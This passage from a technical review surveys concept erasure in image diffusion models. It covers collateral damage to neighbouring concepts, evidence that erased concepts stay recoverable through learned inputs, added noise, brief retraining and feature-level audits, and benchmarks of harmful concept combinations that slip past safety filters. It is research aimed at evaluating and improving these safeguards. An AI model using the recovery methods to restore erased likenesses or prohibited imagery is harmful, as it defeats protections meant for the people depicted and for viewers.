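When the researchers erased the English springer spaniel, its score fell to zero. The scores of the four other breeds (Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and Border collie) also dropped significantly, while those of most vehicles, buildings and musical instruments hardly changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small shelter for church bells. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, and their scores fell whichever concept the researchers erased.

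Bui and colleagues describe the results as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose link strengths are the values of Δ. The strong links join concepts with related meanings. They are also asymmetric, so erasing one concept may damage a second more than erasing the second damages the first.

The damage stayed local when a single concept was erased, but it can spread further when a developer erases several together. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten assorted classes at once. Earlier erasure methods reduced the recognition rate for the other five from 97.6% to between 49.5% and 79.9%.

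SEE also found that erasure damaged the model's ability to draw objects it was supposed to keep. Preserve accuracy, which measures how often the model still draws these objects, fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. The drop was largest for close neighbours of the erased concept. For instance, after four of the methods erased "cup", accuracy on "wine glass" fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* introduced a benchmark called EraseBench, which tests four kinds of neighbour: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, members of the same family (such as goldfish and koi), and things that people often mention together (such as the sun and the moon). It covers more than 100 concepts, with at least ten prompts for each and ten images per prompt. The results for objects that look alike show the dilemma most clearly. They are averages over ten targets, such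 as "cat", with synonyms such as "kitten" and look-alikes such as "cheetah":

| Method | Target still drawn (lower is better) | Synonyms still work (lower is better) | Look-alikes still drawn (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
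| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |

UCE preserved almost all the look-alikes, but synonyms still produced the target about two-thirds of the time. Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, blocked synonyms much better, but accuracy on look-alikes fell by about 20 points. Receler did far more damage to related concepts, where accuracy fell from 92% to 37% within families and from 69% to 23% among artists.

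In one example, after MACE erased "cat" from a model, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced parts of the scene but no animal. Even when a neighbour survives, its quality may suffer. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that should have been unaffected, one from the original model and one from a model edited with UCE. They tended to prefer the original model's pictures for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them, although UCE harmed neighbours the least of the five methods.

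### Where to draw the boundary

*RealEra* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to deal with synonyms and subtypes by erasing nearby concepts along with the target. It reported that after an earlier method had erased "airplane", the name of a specific aircraft still produced an image of an airplane. We can think of the text encoder's lists of numbers as positions in a space. *RealEra* picks random points near the target's position and trains the model to treat them all as a harmless substitute.

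Liu and colleagues measured the cost by erasing "automobile" and testing nine other classes, including birds and cats:

| Version of the method | Synonyms still produce a car | Other classes drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neighbourhood | 22.2% | 98.9% |
| With the neighbourhood | 3.2% | 88.2% |
| With the neighbourhood and a correction | 4.8% | 97.5% |

The correction picks points further from the target and trains the model to respond to them as before. It recovered most of the lost accuracy, but few of the nine classes resemble a car, so they were easy to protect and the test provides little evidence of what happened to vans or tractors. MACE averaged 97% on other classes in the same study but only 55% on SEE's preserved concepts, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts and neighbours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that widening the erasure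 still involves a trade-off, and that the field has no standard definition of an associated concept.

Choosing the substitute carefully is a more precise approach. Bui and colleagues compared seven substitutes for each target. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but erased the target least effectively. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. A close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, was the best choice for preserving other concepts.

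They then automated the choice. For a target e and a possible substitute s, their method uses the loss

L(s) = ‖ε_new(e) − ε_old(s)‖² + λ · ‖ε_new(s) − ε_old(s)‖²

where ε_old and ε_new are the noise predictions of the original and edited models. The method searches for the substitute that makes this loss largest while it trains the edited model to make it smallest. The first term favours substitutes that differ from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second favours concepts that the edit has disturbed, and because damage is local, these tend to be close neighbours. In the experiment that erased five classes at once, the method preserved the other five at 95.6%, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier method. Its erasure was about as thorough, with the target absent from the classifier's top five guesses in 95.7% of images.

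*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) adds a list of neighbours to protect. A language model proposes candidate siblings of the target, which belong to the same broader category but differ in the target's defining features. The method discards those that strongly evoke words associated with the target, then ranks the rest by how naturally they fit into the target's usual prompts. The top-ranked sibling becomes the substitute for the target, and the next best go onto the list.

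Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine targets using an editing method called SPEED. With a general substitute such as "sky", SPEED left the target in 36% of images, and synonyms still produced it 44% of the time. SELECT reduced these figures to 0.5% and 8%, while accuracy on close neighbours rose from 91.6% to 92.5%. The target rate fell from 74.5% to 3% for "dog", and from 8% to zero for "corgi", which was already much easier to erase.

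To investigate this difference, the researchers copied attention layers one at a time from an erased model into the original and measured how much each weakened the target concept. For "corgi", a few layers caused most of the weakening, while for "dog" it was spread across more layers. Concepts with more spread-out effects tended to be harder to erase and more sensitive to the choice of substitute.

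SELECT's gain was large partly because SPEED performed so badly with the general substitutes. When Zhang and colleagues erased celebrities with MACE, which had much less room for improvement, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased faces from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the faces they wanted to keep also fell, from 79% to 77%. They did not use the protective lists in that experiment because one celebrity's best sibling may be another celebrity whom the developer also wants to erase.

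Other methods edit only the parts of an image where the target appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that deciding where to erase does not determine which meanings to preserve, and adds explicit protection for neighbouring concepts.

Using images as well as text can also help to separate a target from its look-alikes. The method in *Beyond Text Prompts* trains on blends of many phrases for the target, together with sample images examined at several scales. After it erased the tench, a freshwater fish, the model drew goldfish correctly in 96% of images, compared with 98% before. With text-only methods, the figure was between 60% and 76%. With an earlier method that also used images, it was only 48%, which the researchers attribute to that method suppressing visual features the target shares with other things. However, the published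 comparison covers only three neighbours for each of two targets.

### A spaniel and its relatives

A developer might want to erase the English springer spaniel from a model but keep other breeds, such as Clumber spaniels and setters. Bui's results suggest that using an empty prompt as the substitute will make the model worse at drawing those other breeds. Using the Clumber spaniel as the substitute should greatly reduce this damage, but anyone who asks for a springer will get a dog that looks rather like one. That may be fine for a breed, but it may not satisfy someone who wants a model to stop imitating their face or artistic style.

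When a user asks for "a dog", the original model may sometimes draw a springer, and an edit tied to the breed's name may not change this. SEE would not count that as a failure because, under its rules, an edit should preserve everything outside the erased branch, including the broader category. A developer who wanted no springers at all would have to change what the model draws for "dog" or inspect the finished pictures.

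Finally, suppose the user describes a medium-sized gundog with long, wavy ears and a brown-and-white coat. Other breeds share each of these features, so the developer can't remove them without damaging the model's pictures of those breeds. If the model draws a springer, it may have combined familiar features in a new way, or it may have used knowledge of the breed that the edit didn't remove.

Methods that preserve neighbours well may make recomposition easier. If a developer protects setters and Clumber spaniels while erasing springers, the model keeps the ears, coats and body shapes from which it could assemble a springer. The filtering experiments suggest that image models can often recombine familiar attributes. SELECT's results for names, synonyms and neighbours don't show whether describing the target would bring it back.

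### Recomposition or incomplete coverage?

Incomplete coverage of names better explains most of the returns in these studies. When a car appears after a developer erases "vehicle", or a cat appears in response to "kitten", the prompt used a word the edit did not reach. The red bird differs slightly because its prompt contains the erased name, and the edit covered that name but not every phrase containing it. Adding "red" does not supply the parts of a bird, so the model must have kept its knowledge of birds, which makes this return a case of residue.

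Zhang and colleagues report that words strongly associated with an erased concept can bring it back even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Such cases are harder to classify, because the model might be assembling the concept from things that usually appear with it, or the associated words might be reactivating an intact memory of it. *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024), an attack study, found that composition raises the rate at which erased concepts reappear.

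All these studies edited versions of Stable Diffusion that could already draw the targets, so the results cannot show whether a model rebuilt the erased concept from its parts or used knowledge that the edit left behind. Distinguishing the two for the springer would require giving the same description to a comparison model trained without the breed.

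## Is the erased concept gone, or only cut off from its name?

If a model generates a springer spaniel after the breed was erased, this counts as recomposition only if the edit had really removed the breed. To find out whether edits remove concepts or only cut them off from their names, several groups have given edited models more than ordinary prompts.

### Two ways to stop a model from drawing something

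Lu and colleagues, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two models of what an edit might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides the image. The network can still generate the target but is no longer guided towards it when a user asks for it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the target unlikely whatever the prompt, without changing how the prompt guides the image.

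Bayes' rule shows the difference. The probability that a model produces image x after prompt c is

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

where P(x) is the probability of the image without any prompt and P(c | x) is again the chance that it counts as an instance of c. An edit can make Van Goghs rare under his name by changing either factor. ESD's training target replaces the second factor with its inverse and leaves the first as it was, so we should expect avoidance from its design alone.

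Avoidance and removal predict different behaviour. Under avoidance, a cue other than the target's name, such as part of a picture, should still be able to bring the target back. Prompts that name the target should produce varied images, because they no longer guide the network towards anything in particular, and other concepts should be little affected. Under removal, no cue should bring the target back. Prompts still guide the network, so naming the target should produce the closest thing the network can still draw, and the edit should damage related concepts more.

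### What the tests found

Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of them, UCE and RECE, appeared in the previous section. Two others are versions of ESD. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u retrains the other layers. Gradient ascent trains the network to make images of the target less likely. Task Vector trains a copy to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the target and trains against them.

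The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target. "Learned input" means a computer searched for an input that would bring the target back. "Unfinished picture" means the original model began the image and the edited model took over after 5 of 50 steps. "Added noise" means the researchers used the ordinary prompt but made the generation process more random.

| Method | Target's name | Learned input | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
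|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested only with the target's name. Lu and colleagues class UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as the clearest case of removal. Task Vector and STEREO are mixed. STEREO's rate rose from 3% to 21% when the original model did ten steps instead of five. Task Vector resisted most learned inputs, but it recognisably filled in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

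These tests differ in how much information about the target they give the model. A learned input can carry such information, and an unfinished picture comes from a model that still has the concept, so some of those successes may come from information the test supplied. The noise test adds no information beyond the target's name, so the 22–31% for UCE and ESD is the best evidence in the table that some of the concept remains. Even those figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers made several attempts and kept the picture that most resembled the target. The classification scores for filling in masked pictures are very weak evidence, because the classifier judged the whole image, including the part the researchers had left visible, and even gradient ascent scored 62%.

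The replacement pictures fit the predictions better. As the researchers strengthened each edit, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent alternative to the target, while ESD produced a variety. This is weak evidence by itself because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, avoidance can also produce a consistent alternative. We would expect that from an edit that redirects the target to a fixed substitute.

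Gradient ascent and STEREO were the most reliable at keeping the target out of images, but models edited with them drew unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time, compared with 75% for UCE (last column of the table). This makes recomposition hard to study, because a model that has become worse at drawing everything will also draw fewer springers. If it fails to draw one from a description, the edit may have damaged its ability to draw the ears and coat as well as the breed. Models edited by gentler methods can still draw the parts well, but they can probably still draw the springer too.

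### Starting points and retraining

A diffusion model starts from random noise, which helps determine the finished picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether models edited to erase a concept still had plausible starting noise for pictures of it. They examined nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style. For existing pictures of an erased concept, they found starting noise from which the edited models closely reproduced the pictures. They also found that many different noise patterns could lead to the same picture.

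To judge whether these starting points were plausible, they calculated a ratio:

relative distance = D(target pictures, random noise) / D(unrelated pictures, random noise)

D measures how far the likelihoods of a group's starting points differ from those of ordinary random noise. A ratio of 1 means the target's starting points are no more unusual than those for unrelated pictures, and a thorough erasure should push the ratio far above 1. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the original.

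So the edits had not made pictures of the target very improbable, which counts against destruction-based removal. But Rusanovsky and colleagues derived each starting point from the picture itself. Each starting point has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image, so it could contain much of the picture. A network that had never seen a church might also turn the right noise into one. The researchers compared the edited models with the original, which doesn't show how much of the church came from the network.

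Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how easily further training could reverse an erasure. They erased ten objects with ESD and UCE, then briefly retrained the edited models in two ways. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object:

| Method | Before erasure | After erasure | After training that reversed the edit | After training on example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
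| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang timed the retraining on the cassette player, and it took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The cassette player was an odd choice because the original model drew a recognisable one only 7% of the time. Still, the experiment shows that someone who has the weights can undo these erasures quickly and with little computing power.

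It is less clear whether the concepts were dormant, as the title suggests. Training on example pictures can teach a model a concept it never had, as Creţu and colleagues showed with the new Pokémon. The other kind of training would be better evidence that some of the concept remained if the edited model supplied its own training signal. Liu and Zhang's text implies that it did, but their notation suggests that the signal may have come from the original model, in which case this training also put the concept back.

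A fairer test would give the same training to a model that had never learned the concept and compare how fast the two models improved. Deeb and Roger did not need a second model because they retrained on some facts and tested on unrelated ones. That method would be hard to use with pictures, since a model learns a lot about other churches from pictures of a few.

### Looking inside an edited model

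Another approach examines the network's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can see which features respond to a concept, such as a cat, and alter them without changing the original network's weights.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used this tool to audit six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases to test. The researchers looked for features that responded less to the target concept after the edit. They then gave the edited model a fixed signal, based on how about 30 of these features had responded in the original model, and checked whether the target appeared in new scenes. As a control, they gave it a similar signal on randomly chosen features.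 They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the control and the difference was statistically significant.

By this standard, concepts returned in 40 of the 67 combinations:

| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

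Bicycles returned after every erasure method tested on them, but Monet's style never did. The total is generous because it counts a combination as recovered if either of two rules for choosing where to intervene succeeded. Alone, the rules recovered 22 and 37 combinations.

Some of the recovered images were also poor. The detector sometimes responded to cat fur in a picture with no cat. For cats erased with UCE, it detected a cat in 76% of the main test pictures. In a new test with the settings fixed beforehand, it detected cats in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 for the control. That result fell short of the researchers' own threshold. Three people judged another sample and agreed that 10 of 20 pictures showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

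The edited models had therefore kept at least an ability to respond to a signal about the target. The signal came from the original model and could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it, so it clearly carried information of its own. Shi and colleagues leave open how much the edited models had retained.

The models also likely retained a lot, because five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention layers. Whatever the other layers had learned about drawing cats must still have been there. ESD-u, which changes those other layers instead, resisted the audit better, but five of its 13 concepts still returned.

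Nearly all of this evidence comes from an old model. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) points out that methods built around cross-attention do not work with newer image models, which combine text and picture in a different kind of layer. Shi and colleagues ran one small test on Flux, one of these newer models, after erasing the English springer with another method. The springer appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with their signal and 8 of 48 with the control, a difference too small to tell us much.

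### What a mathematical guarantee covers

No matter how many tests a model passes, another test might still recover the erased concept. A proof could rule that out, but only for the cases it covers.

The best-known guarantee concerns a representation, the list of numbers x that a network computes for an input at some layer. Each input has a label z, which records whether the concept is present. A linear predictor tries to work out the label by computing b + Wx, a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

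- No linear predictor does better on average than the best constant guess, which ignores x, under any convex loss (a large family of penalties for wrong predictions that includes the usual ones).
- The average of x is the same for every value of z.
- Every component of x has zero covariance with every component of z.

Their method, LEACE, transforms a representation so that it meets these conditions. Among all transformations that multiply x by a matrix and add a constant, it makes the smallest average squared change:

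r(x) = x − S⁺ P S (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of x. The matrix S rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that covary with the label, and S⁺ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values. In a test on short biographies, linear classifiers predicted a person's gender no better than chance after LEACE was applied, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

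The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors, as the two coins from the first section show. Let x record both results as 0 or 1, and let the concept be their exclusive-or. When the coins match, x is (0, 0) or (1, 1), with an average of (½, ½). When they differ, x is (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the average is again (½, ½). The conditions already hold, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. But a nonlinear predictor can still recover the concept exactly by checking whether the two numbers differ.

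Reading it takes very little extra machinery. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied what happens when a classifier makes a prediction from an erased representation and a second classifier tries to infer the concept from that prediction. They proved two results, both for concepts with two values:

- **Two outputs:** Suppose the classifiers are log-linear, meaning that they turn linear scores into probabilities, and round each probability to one of two fixed values. If such classifiers can extract less than ε bits about the concept from the representation, they can also extract less than ε bits from the prediction of a two-output classifier.
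- **Several outputs:** Suppose linear boundaries divide the representation into K regions, and all the points in a region share the same value of the concept. Even if the representation is protected against log-linear classifiers, for every η > 0 there is a log-linear classifier with K outputs whose prediction reveals more than 1 − η bits about the concept. The maximum is one bit.

In the coin example, a classifier with four outputs can identify which corner of the square x lies in, and a second classifier can map that corner to whether the coins match. The boundary between any two outputs is a straight line, but choosing the highest of four scores is nonlinear.

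Ravfogel and colleagues also used an earlier linear method to erase gender from representations of biographies. Classifiers with four to eight outputs, trained to reveal gender, recovered almost all of it. This doesn't show that every classifier would reveal gender after erasure. With two outputs, classifiers trained to predict professions revealed much less about gender than those trained to reveal it.

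Neither result can certify a whole generative model. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, not just two, and an image model passes each representation through many more nonlinear layers. LEACE's guarantee also applies only to averages over a particular dataset. Those averages can match overall but differ within a subgroup, which is why *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a separate condition for each subgroup. Users can also write prompts unlike anything in the dataset. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only whether a concept can be detected at one layer. The rest of the network may still be able to draw the concept, and someone could retrain the weights.

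Belrose and colleagues tried to extend the protection by applying LEACE at every layer of a language model. When they removed the distinction between nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Parts of speech are an extreme case because a language model uses them constantly, but the result shows that even linear removal can make a model's predictions much worse. The researchers also conjecture that no practical method can protect a representation from every nonlinear predictor without damaging it, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

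### Is unreachable good enough?

Developers who run a model on their own servers can object that most of these tests don't apply to them. A user who can only type prompts can't supply an unfinished picture, alter the model's internal features or retrain it. If no typed prompt produces the target, it matters little in practice whether the weights still contain it.

This is a good argument for controlling what a service produces, but a much weaker one for removing something from the model entirely, such as a private person's likeness. It also assumes that typed prompts can't produce the target, which is untrue for many methods. Lu and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would restore the target, and it succeeded in 27% of pictures after UCE, 17% after ESD-u and 4% after STEREO. That search used the internals of the edited models, which users of a hosted service can't access,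 but the adjectives and subtypes in the previous section got past erasure without any search.

A hosting company has other defences, such as filtering prompts and finished pictures, suspending accounts, and repairing the model when someone finds a gap. Erasure only has to reduce the number of requests that reach those defences, so a fall from 75% to a few percent when prompts name the target is useful.

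The argument fails if the service accepts uploaded pictures or lets customers train their own versions of the model. Liu and Zhang call this a potential paradox, because the tools that teach a model to draw a customer's dog can also teach it an erased concept.

Releasing the weights removes the company's other defences and lets anyone with the skill run every test in this section. This matters less if the original model is already public, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, because anyone who wants the erased concept can use the original. Erasure then mainly protects people who don't want to see the concept.

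Recovering a concept is harder when the developer erased it before first releasing the model, because outsiders have no original from which to take signals or unfinished pictures. They can still add noise or retrain. Even if the concept were completely removed, they could teach it to the model again with example pictures. Residue can reduce the training needed, and it may let them use fewer pictures or none. Needing fewer pictures hardly matters for churches, which anyone can photograph. It matters much more for imagery that is illegal to possess, or for a person of whom few photographs exist, because the lack of examples would otherwise be an obstacle.

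## What if each part is harmless and only the combination is not?

A developer who wants to erase springer spaniels from a model has a named concept to target. Some unwanted pictures contain no such concept, because each part is acceptable on its own and only the combination is harmful. Erasing either part would also prevent the model from making many ordinary pictures. If the developer leaves both, a model that can combine familiar concepts will probably be able to combine these.

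Researchers first studied how to recognize such combinations. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk, even though the skunk picture is harmless on its own.

### Memes that are hateful only as a whole

Kiela's team at Facebook built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether a model can judge a picture and its caption together. They discarded memes containing slurs, which are offensive whatever the picture shows. Trained annotators labelled the rest using a written definition of hate speech. For each hateful meme, the annotators then tried to make "benign confounders", copies with the picture or the caption changed just enough to make the meme harmless. For the skunk meme, they could replace the skunk with the roses, or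 keep the skunk and change the caption to a plain remark about how skunks smell. A model that flags the original because of its caption alone or its picture alone will also flag one of these harmless copies.

In the test set, 40% of the memes were hateful only when the picture and caption were combined, and another 40% were benign confounders. Half the memes were hateful, so guessing would score 50%. Models given only the picture scored about 53%, a model given only the caption scored 62.8%, and the best model given both scored 69.5%. People scored 84.7%. Unlike the single coins in the first section, the captions alone carried some information, but adding the picture improved the 2020 models' scores only a little.

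Models have since nearly closed the gap. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.4% to 83.5% by training it in stages. They first trained it on explanations of the training memes, written using background from Wikipedia, then on the labels, and finally on the memes it was still unsure about. Training on the labels alone gave 75.6%, while training on the explanations and then the labels gave 81.9%. So a good part of what the model lacked was knowledge of what people associate with the things in the picture. Most of the remaining errors were on memes with no insulting words and no obvious target.

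The comparison with people is only rough because studies of this collection use different test sets, as *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) notes. Its own system scored 80.1% on several of them pooled. General-purpose models can also do fairly well without special training. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.8% on 354 memes from another collection, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

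### TwoHamsters

An image model can also produce such combinations. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, built a benchmark for this called TwoHamsters, after an animal that lives alone and fights when kept with another. Let F(x) be 1 if x is safe according to platform rules and human judgement, and 0 if it is not. Let G(v₁ ⊕ v₂) be the picture that a system produces when someone asks it to combine the concepts v₁ and v₂. The benchmark covers cases where

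F(v₁) = 1, F(v₂) = 1 and F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0

To find such cases, the researchers had a language model propose pairs while taking the roles of people of different ages, occupations, faiths and ethnic groups. Experts kept 51 pairs. The mildest include a gambling chip with playing cards, and garbage with a city. Others concern racial and religious stereotypes, drugs, violence and sexual content.

Another language model wrote about 100,000 prompts. Automatic checks and three human reviewers cut these to 5,851 prompts for pairs of concepts and 11,702 for single concepts. Extra prompts for editing pictures and for safe combinations bring the benchmark to about 20,000.

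A simple way to score a model is to count how often it avoids producing an unsafe combination. But a model that draws the cards and forgets the chip avoids it too, and nobody would call that a safety feature. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate two rates. Let N be the number of pictures, B the number in which both concepts appear, and U the number in which both appear and the picture is unsafe:

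defence rate = 1 − U/N

conditional defence rate = 1 − U/B

Here are the results for five of the ten text-to-image models they tested, in order of how often each model drew both concepts:

| Model | Both concepts drawn | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61.24% | 44.81% | 9.88% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
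| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has by far the highest ordinary defence rate, largely because it often fails to draw both concepts. Out of every 1,000 prompts, it drew both in only about 486 pictures, and 415 of those were unsafe. The defence rate counts the other 585 pictures out of the 1,000 as successes, including 514 that didn't show both concepts.

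Even the 14.67% may make the older model look safer than it is. The conditional rate includes any picture that contains each concept, even if the model hasn't related them as the prompt asked. An older model that draws both things but places them apart is therefore credited with a defence when it may only have failed to follow the prompt.

The same gap appears in commercial systems. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-image-2 a picture of one concept and asked it to add the other, the model had a defence rate of 69.9% but a conditional rate of 26.9%. It often failed to produce a picture containing both concepts.

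FLUX.1's near-zero defence rate was close to guaranteed, because the researchers used FLUX.1 to choose the prompts. They kept a prompt only if FLUX.1's picture matched the requested concepts and the reviewers then found that it showed the intended harm. They did not use Stable Diffusion 3.5 to select prompts, and it did almost as badly, so the general pattern doesn't depend on FLUX.1.

The automatic judge that scored the pictures raises a more serious doubt, because the researchers had trained it on the benchmark itself. Its verdicts correlated well with human ratings on TwoHamsters pictures (0.83) but much less well on combinations from another collection outside its training data (0.49). In TwoHamsters, the unsafe pictures show both members of a pair, while most of the safe ones show a single concept. The judge may have partly learned to label a picture unsafe whenever both members appear,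 which would push every model's conditional rate towards zero.

### Pairs that a filter has never seen

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether existing filters could catch the unsafe pictures from FLUX.1. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none of them, because it detects explicit content and most of these pictures have none. LLaVA-Guard, a more general model for judging images, caught 47%. The best single filter, which reads only the prompt, caught 83%, and combining it with an image filter raised this to 92%. However, the published figures imply that the prompt filter flagged about 35% of the harmless examples. These false alarms barely affected its overall score because the test contained roughly ten unsafe examples for every safe one, but they would matter a great deal on a real service, where most requests are harmless.

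The researchers then trained an image detector called MultiHeaded on half of the benchmark. Before training, its recall, the share of unsafe pictures it caught, was 21.46%. After training, recall was 90.56% on other pictures of the same pairs but only 68.26% on pairs the detector had not seen. A second detector showed a smaller drop, from 84.87% on the same pairs to 69.89% on unseen ones.

A recall of 68% is still three times the detector's earlier recall, so some of what it learned carried over to new pairs. The test may have been easier than it sounds, though, because several pairs share a concept. A flame, for example, appears with a city, a school and a cathedral, so a new pair could contain a concept the detector had already seen.

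False alarms also increased on unseen pairs. The published F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, imply that precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) fell from about 68% to 50%. The exact figures depend on the mix of pictures in the test, but a detector that is wrong about half the pictures it flags would be hard to use without people checking its decisions.

### Erasing a combination

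A developer can also try to make the model itself unable to combine the two concepts. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as making pictures of a chosen theme much less likely while barely changing the model's ability to depict other themes. The definition refers to a theme because many prompts can describe the same combination. To prevent pictures of underage driving, for example, a developer has to cover "child driving a car" as well as prompts for a girl driving a van or a teenager driving on a motorway.

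Their method, CoGFD, begins with two copies of GPT-4. One lists phrases that express the same theme and breaks each phrase into its separate concepts, and the other corrects the first one's mistakes. The method then retrains the image model's cross-attention layers. For any prompt p, it measures how far the edited model's noise predictions have moved from the original's:

D(p) = Σ ‖ε_new(x, p, t) − ε_old(x, p, t)‖

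The sum covers only the early steps t, when the model determines the large shapes in a picture. Training makes D large for prompts that describe the combination and keeps it small for prompts that describe only one part.

Restricting the sum to the early steps makes a big difference. Nie and colleagues scored how well pictures matched their prompts before and after the edit. Training on the first quarter of the steps lowered the score from 33.1 to 22.4 for the combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their parts. Training on the last quarter, when the model fills in detail, lowered the combinations' score only to 31.0.

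To see what else the method damaged, the researchers erased 100 combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat drawn as a sketch. They trained each model until a classifier no longer recognised the erased combination, and then asked for combinations that shared one member with it, such as a cat in another style or another animal as a sketch:

| Method | Object recognised | Style recognised |
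|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

The methods designed for single concepts mostly removed the sketched cat by damaging cats, sketches or both. SalUn, which edits only the weights most closely tied to the target, preserved the objects but lost the styles, while CoGFD preserved most of both.

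CoGFD also worked on phrases it wasn't trained on. For each of ten harmful themes, Nie and colleagues trained on one phrase and tested on 99 others. Human judges found the unwanted theme in fewer pictures after CoGFD than after any of the five other methods. Most of the themes concerned minors, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

CoGFD did much less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on SDXL, a larger model than the Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Nie's team had edited. They erased the ten pairs with the most prompts (one sentence of their paper says four, but the rest of it says ten). The table shows CoGFD with three other erasure methods and a negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid and changes no weights:

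| Method | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Both concepts drawn | Other pairs drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 22.75% | 6.22% | 81.28% | 88.52% |
| Negative prompt | 34.12% | 9.82% | 71.44% | 71.75% |
| CoGFD | 37.57% | 11.78% | 69.64% | 74.48% |
| UCE | 38.60% | 10.76% | 65.67% | 70.17% |
| ESD | 39.87% | 14.89% | 66.85% | 71.85% |
| KSCU | 44.62% | 13.13% | 61.00% | 71.41% |

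KSCU, which several of the same researchers had developed, nearly doubled the defence rate, from 22.75% to 44.62%. But most of that gain came from a drop of 20 percentage points in the share of pictures with both concepts. When both concepts did appear, the picture was still unsafe about 87% of the time. Retention of unrelated concepts (last column) fell from 88.52% to 71.41%.

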